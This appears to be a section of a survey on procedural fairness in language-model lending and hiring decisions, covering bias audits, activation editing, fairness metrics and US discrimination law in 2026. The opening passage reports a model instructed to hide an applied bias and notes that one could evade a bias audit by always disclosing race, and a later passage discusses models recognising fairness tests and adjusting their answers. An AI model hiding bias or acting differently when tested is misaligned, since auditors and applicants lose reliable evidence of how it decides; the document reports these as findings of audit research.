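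To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and hide it, and the test found 34 of 40 hidden biases. But the test measures disclosure more than fairness. On one question about race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant, which still counts as disclosure. A model could therefore avoid being flagged for hidden bias by mentioning race every time, even if race still affected its decisions.

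### Equal decisions with unequal reasons

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, measured both the decisions and the stated reasons of four models. They started with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each application they made a second version with the same finances but the details of an income-matched, mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. This gave 8,373 pairs. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose from nine standard reasons for any refusal.

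The researchers made 15 comparisons per model, one for each of three minority groups in each of five states. They compared reasons only where a model had refused both versions.

| Model | Average gap in refusal rates | Comparisons with significantly more reasons for the minority neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 |
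| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 12 of 15 |

Mistral-7B would pass most audits of its decisions, but the reasons it gave for refusals differed sharply. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave the reason "other" in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the White versions of the same applications. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in seven comparisons, although the files contained no credit history.

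These reasons are weak evidence of how the models reached their decisions, because the prompt asked for the decision first, and text that a model writes later can't affect what it has already written. But the reasons still matter to applicants, who can't correct a problem identified only as "other". An instruction to follow fair-lending law raised the number of comparisons in which "other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood from 20 to 35 out of 60.

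Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, recorded more of the steps before a decision. They set up hiring committees of language-model agents, running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5 Flash, that assessed candidates, argued and voted. A career gap hardly changed a candidate's chance of being hired. But in their private assessments, the GPT-5.4-mini agents flagged concerns about career gaps for 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without. In the British version, the agents asked for further investigation of 35.7% of Black candidates and 30.5% of White candidates.

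The "private assessments" are fields that the researchers told the agents to fill in, so they too are written output. The similar hiring rates are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear, because in a follow-up experiment the committees hired about 93% of candidates before any correction, which left little room for the rates to differ.

### Editing the activity inside a model

A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers, called *activations*, at every layer of its network. Researchers can change these numbers while the model runs and see whether its decisions change.

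Karvonen and Marks used this to remove information about race and sex from four open models. They first ran each model on invented scenarios about people from different groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction $u$ for race, and another for sex. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

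$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If the average positions for Black and White people were 2 and 6, for example, the edit would move every activation to 4 along the direction and leave its perpendicular components unchanged.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumés indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so it seems to carry information about race, not just particular names.

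Removing a representation shows that a model relied on it only if the edit is specific, meaning that it removes little else. Karvonen and Marks checked this with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and with the share of candidates that each model accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
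| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The evidence is good for Gemma-2 27B, which hardly changed on either measure, but weaker for Gemma-3 12B. The researchers say acceptance rates changed mainly because the edit corrected bias, but raising the less favoured group's rate to close a 12-point gap would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

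Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of applications with White-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 12 and the Black-sounding name in 10. Yet the average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew through the network until just before the last layer.

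The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting multiples of it from the activations for refused applications with Black names produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to change than decisions on those with White names.

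This shows that information linked to race can change the model's decisions, but not that it does so in ordinary use, because no real name produces a push of that size. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. Those differences were smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect is about race. But multiplying a smaller difference by the same number also gives a weaker push, so a better control would make the pushes equally strong.

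This model would probably score well on EDiff, since its decisions and its confidence in them barely depend on the name. The fairness of its process depends on whether the "internal decision process" in Wang and colleagues' definition includes information that a model holds but doesn't use.

An edit meant to change one concept in a model can also change others. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that ideally stand for one concept each. In two small Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients. Turning it up raised the share of patients the models classified as likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, and the models' explanations never mentioned race. But the feature also responded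 to words about cocaine and prison, so turning it up may have added those concepts as well as race.

An auditor who only removes features can also miss the influence of race. In more realistic clinical tasks, Ahsan and Wallace found that changing only the patient's stated race significantly changed the models' leaning towards "yes" or "no", but removing every race feature they had identified changed that leaning by less than 3%.

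### Newer models

Most of this evidence on process comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested three newer commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two newer open models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) by changing the names on job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

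The models may have adjusted their answers to the undisguised requests because they recognised a fairness test, but the researchers still found no racial effect when they disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality. When asked what a request was for, the models described the undisguised version as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and the disguised version 2% of the time. The disguised hiring test was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and medical tests were not.

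These results don't establish how the newer models would behave in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran measured only outcomes, and they used minimal prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off. The older models in Karvonen and Marks's study also looked fair until the prompts included details of a real company. Editing activations requires access to a model's weights, which are available for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 but not for the three commercial models.

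These studies examine both a model's decisions and evidence of how it made them, but their outcome tests mostly use altered copies of the same file, which can't reveal a gap between real groups. None of the studies compared a language model's GPF_FAE, EDiff or CEC with its demographic parity or equalized odds among real applicants.

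## Voice, correction and law beyond the process metrics

GPF_FAE, EDiff and CEC measure only the model, which is one part of the procedure. A refused applicant also deals with an application form, a file that may contain mistakes, and staff who may or may not reopen the case. Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure apply to all of these, but the three metrics test only part of the first rule and part of the second.

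### What the metrics leave out

| Leventhal's rule | What the three metrics test | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the model reasons alike about people from different groups | Whether the lender keeps the same rule over time |
| Bias suppression | Whether the model favours a group | Whether the lender has a stake in the result |
| Accuracy | Nothing | Mistakes in a person's file |
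| Correctability | Nothing | Whether an applicant can get a decision changed |
| Representativeness | Nothing | Whether applicants had any say in the rule |
| Ethicality | Nothing | Whether the inputs are morally proper |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues came closer to the last two rules by surveying the public about which inputs a model may use. Later researchers measured how a model uses its inputs but did not ask the public.

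Suppose a clerical error lists ten level-3 applicants from each group at level 2. Under the common rule, the lender refuses all twenty. Approval rates fall to 50% and 30%, and the gap stays at 20 points. If applicants are matched exactly on recorded income, the rule still scores perfectly on all three metrics, because it treats applicants with the same records the same way.

If the lender corrects any file on request, and eight of the ten from A complain but only two of the ten from B, the approval rates become 58% for A and 32% for B. The complaints process has widened the gap by six points, although the model treats the two groups no differently than before.

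Being heard can matter to people even when it doesn't change the outcome. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells a case from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler. A court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, the best result she could have had. She still left angry because the judge never listened to her evidence, which she thought was compelling.

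*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites evidence that people's views of an algorithm's fairness also depend heavily on whether they got a favourable outcome. A lender that surveyed only the people it lent to would learn little about its procedure. A better survey would compare people who got the same decision, some after a hearing and some without one.

### A property of a model or of an institution

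In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) argue that machine-learning researchers took the term "procedural justice" from law and narrowed its meaning. They criticize Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2018 work for treating the inputs as a proxy for the process, which they call a "narrow and misguided view". In law, they say, procedural justice means reaching just outcomes through repeated steps and close scrutiny of the institutions that guide human decisions. They want researchers to study the system around an algorithm, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether its operators exercise due diligence.

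GPF_FAE and its successors answer only a small part of this objection, because they too stop at the edge of the model.

The best reply is that a narrow property can be tested. Xiang and Raji themselves point out that discrimination is, in theory, easier to measure in an algorithm than in people. An auditor can run the same files through a model twice, with one entry changed the second time. The same test would be less reliable on a loan officer, who would remember the first batch.

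That is a good reason to keep the metrics, but not to define a fair procedure by them. Parts of an institution's conduct can also be tested. American lenders, for example, must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *Comment for 1002.6*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretations of the regulation, an applicant can ask a lender to consider credit history that no credit bureau reports, and the lender must do so if it would normally consider history of that type. An auditor could submit such requests from both groups and count how many the lender honours. This would test voice directly, but the auditor would need access to the lender's staff as well as its model.

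### An equal say among several people

Caiata and colleagues try to express voice mathematically. They study *bandits*, programs that choose repeatedly among several options and learn from the results which one works best. In their version, each choice affects several people, and an option that is good for one may be bad for another.

A *policy* gives each option $k$ a probability $p_k$. With $N$ people, the policy is procedurally fair if it can be divided into $N$ equal shares, one per person, with each person's share going only to their favourite option or options. The score for any other policy is the largest total that can be assigned in this way:

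$$\mathrm{PF}=\max_{y\ge 0}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{k\in F_i} y_{ik} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in F_i} y_{ik}\le \frac{1}{N}\ \text{ for each person } i,\qquad \sum_{i:\,k\in F_i} y_{ik}\le p_k\ \text{ for each option } k$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of person $i$'s favourites and $y_{ik}$ is the part of their share that goes to option $k$. A fair policy has a score of 1.

In the paper's example, two people get a reward of 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and a third person gets the reverse. An equal say means choosing the first option two-thirds of the time. Choosing each option half the time gives everyone the same expected reward, but the first two people then have only half the probability between them instead of two-thirds, so the score is 5/6. The scores for three policies are:

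| Goal of the policy | Chance of the first option | Equal say | Equality of rewards | Total reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Highest total | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Each goal has exactly one best policy here, and the three policies differ. Caiata and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise for any group size $N$ of two or more. In their construction, one person gets a reward below 1 from the first option and nothing from the second, while everyone else gets 1 from the second and nothing from the first. An equal say gives the first option a probability of $1/N$. Equal rewards require a higher probability, and the highest total requires zero. The three goals do not conflict in this way for every set of preferences. If everyone has the same favourite, always choosing it satisfies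 both equal say and highest total.

The program doesn't know people's favourites at first. It tries each option once, then picks an option at random in a shrinking share of rounds. At the setting used in the experiment, that share is about 13% in round 1,000 and 3% in round 100,000. The program keeps an option on a person's list of possible favourites until the evidence rules it out. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds with a wrong list grows more slowly than the total number of rounds.

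To see how much an equal say costs, they calculated the best policies for 7,776 artificial cases with two to ten people and two to ten options. These are three of the six policies they compared, with average scores:

| Goal of the policy | Equal say | Equality of rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equal rewards | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Highest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

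They also used 50 voters' real rankings of four candidates. The policy with the highest total reward scored only 0.38 on equal say, while the equal-say policy kept 90% of the total reward. The voters supplied only rankings, which the researchers turned into rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1, so the 90% figure depends on those values.

The equality scores make people's rewards look more equal than they are because the formula squares the differences between them. Where perfect equality is possible, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

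A more serious objection is that an equal say can prevent a sensible compromise. In another of the paper's examples, the first option gives the first person a reward of 1 and the second person 0, while the second option gives them 0.99 and 1. An equal say means choosing each option half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5 on average. Compared with always choosing the second option, the second person loses half of the possible reward so that the first can gain 0.005. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value having one's favourite represented for its own sake. But two people with a real voice could discuss the choice, and the first would probably agree to the second option.

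In Thibaut and Walker's terms, this definition gives people decision control but not process control. It divides up the power to settle the result, but nobody presents evidence or hears reasons. The woman with the traffic ticket lacked process control.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results in law

American discrimination law has two main concepts. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that hurts one group more, without sufficient justification. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of race or ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination* is a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage,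 unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

Disparate treatment and direct discrimination resemble procedural unfairness, and disparate impact and indirect discrimination resemble distributive unfairness. Xiang and Raji explain why these legal concepts are not equivalent to the fairness concepts, though machine-learning papers often treat them as if they were.

An outcome gap is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The defendant can then justify the practice, and the plaintiff can respond by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. If applicants challenged the lender's common rule in a court that allowed such claims, they would start with the gap of 20 points. The lender would reply that income predicts repayment. The applicants might then show that a rule using both income and a record of paying rent predicts repayment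 equally well and refuses fewer people from B. Most of the argument would therefore be about the process, which demographic parity doesn't measure.

Disparate treatment usually depends on intent, and Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm can't have intent. They call it "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected attribute in a model. The law is also symmetrical with respect to race and sex, so members of a majority can sue over a policy that helps a minority. GPF_FAE is symmetrical in the same way.

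This symmetry can make it risky to repair an unfair result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test under which no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some computer scientists concluded that the law might forbid correcting an algorithm's bias afterwards. Other scholars read the case more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test. On that reading, a lender is freer to change a model before using it than to reverse decisions already made.

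Xiang and Raji note that American courts barred universities from using racial quotas or awarding bonus points for race, but let them consider race as one factor in a judgment of the whole person. This encouraged universities to be vague about how much race counted, while an auditor would want them to be explicit. The Supreme Court went further in 2023, ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The European directive, by contrast, lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin.

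Some technical definitions have no legal counterpart. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) criticises measures of whether a model treats places equally, because they omit residents' legally protected attributes. A lender could satisfy such a measure and still discriminate by race within every district.

### Whether different reasoning is unlawful

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* makes a strong legal claim for the CEC score, arguing that approving two similar applicants from different groups for different reasons "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA". Its example is a lender that approves men and women at equal rates but judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history.

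The claim is well founded for a human lender who does this because of sex. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives the official interpretation in force since July 21, 2026. The ban on discrimination covers the criteria for judging applicants, and applies "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". One example of a violation is requiring more documents from a minority applicant than from a similarly situated non-minority applicant, and this example does not depend on the lender refusing the loan. Comparing "similarly situated" applicants is close to the idea behind matched pairs.

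The claim is weaker for a model. Under the same commentary, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as a variable but no other protected attribute, so a model that takes sex as an input breaks the rule whatever its explanations look like. EDiff is nearly useless for checking a lender that obeys the rule, because age is the only protected attribute in the record that can be switched.

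If sex is not an input, any difference in reasoning must come through other inputs. The CFPB currently holds that ECOA prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of helping or hurting a group. If a network learned a proxy by itself, the ban would not seem to cover it. The case is harder if an audit reveals the proxy and the lender keeps it, because the lender then knows that the criterion hurts a group but may not intend it to.

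Applied to the lender, with race as the protected attribute, the two legal concepts give these results:

| Lender's rule | Approval rates, A and B | Disparate treatment under Regulation B | Possible disparate impact, where the law allows the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 60%, 40% | No | Yes, unless the lender can justify using income |
| Bonus rule | 60%, 60% | Yes | No gap in approvals |
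| Bonus for postcodes where 90% of B and 10% of A live | 62%, 58% | Only if the lender meant the postcodes to favour a group | Small gap |
| Employer's income figure for A, tax office's for B | 60%, 40% | Yes, because race decides which figure counts | Same as the common rule |

The last rule supports the paper's claim, since it gives people with equal incomes the same decision and is still unlawful. But it is unlawful because it uses race, which an auditor could find by listing the model's inputs. A high CEC score alone doesn't establish that a model uses race, because matched applicants can also differ in credit history or savings.

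ECOA protects age, but the CFPB lets a lender use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, each with the inputs that best predict repayment in that age range. Two applicants with the same finances can therefore lawfully get loans for different reasons. A lender may also give extra points to applicants aged 62 or over, but may not give them fewer points than the most favoured younger group.

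A lender can also break the rules while applying the same reasoning to every applicant. Suppose a model learns that people with part-time jobs default more often, and counts all part-time income at half its value. The model could pass all three process metrics, but the CFPB bars lenders from automatically discounting part-time income and requires any discount to reflect the applicant's actual circumstances. This requirement is closer to Leventhal's rule of accuracy than to his rule of consistency.

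Checking for unequal treatment also requires data on which groups people belong to. Regulation B restricts the use of such data in judging applicants but makes an exception for lenders that test themselves. Xiang and Raji want researchers to explain to lawmakers why auditors need wider access to this data, since removing protected attributes also removes the means of detecting discrimination.

### American enforcement in late 2026

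The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include it (as quoted in *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

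The CFPB's final rule of April 22, 2026 removed references to the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the credit rules in Regulation B. Those references dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes the replacement text, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The rule took effect on July 21.

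The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and limited special purpose credit programs, which let lenders use a protected attribute to decide who is eligible. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). These programs had been the main lawful way to use something like the lender's bonus.

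Federal credit rules now deal only with unequal treatment. Whether the use of a neutral input breaks those rules depends on intention, which the procedural metrics GPF_FAE and CEC cannot detect. A bad score could at most give an investigator a reason to look at how the developers chose the inputs.

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows such claims. A mortgage lender could therefore comply with Regulation B and still lose a Fair Housing Act case over the same model.

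Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. Fair-housing and consumer groups, with two private companies, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

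New Jersey has adopted its own rule on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down in September 2026. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Disparate-impact law in its usual form lets a lender defend its use of income, or switch to other neutral inputs that predict repayment as well and exclude fewer people. The association's argument would be strong if lenders instead had to equalise approval rates while counting income exactly as before, since only a bonus for group membership could then close the gap.
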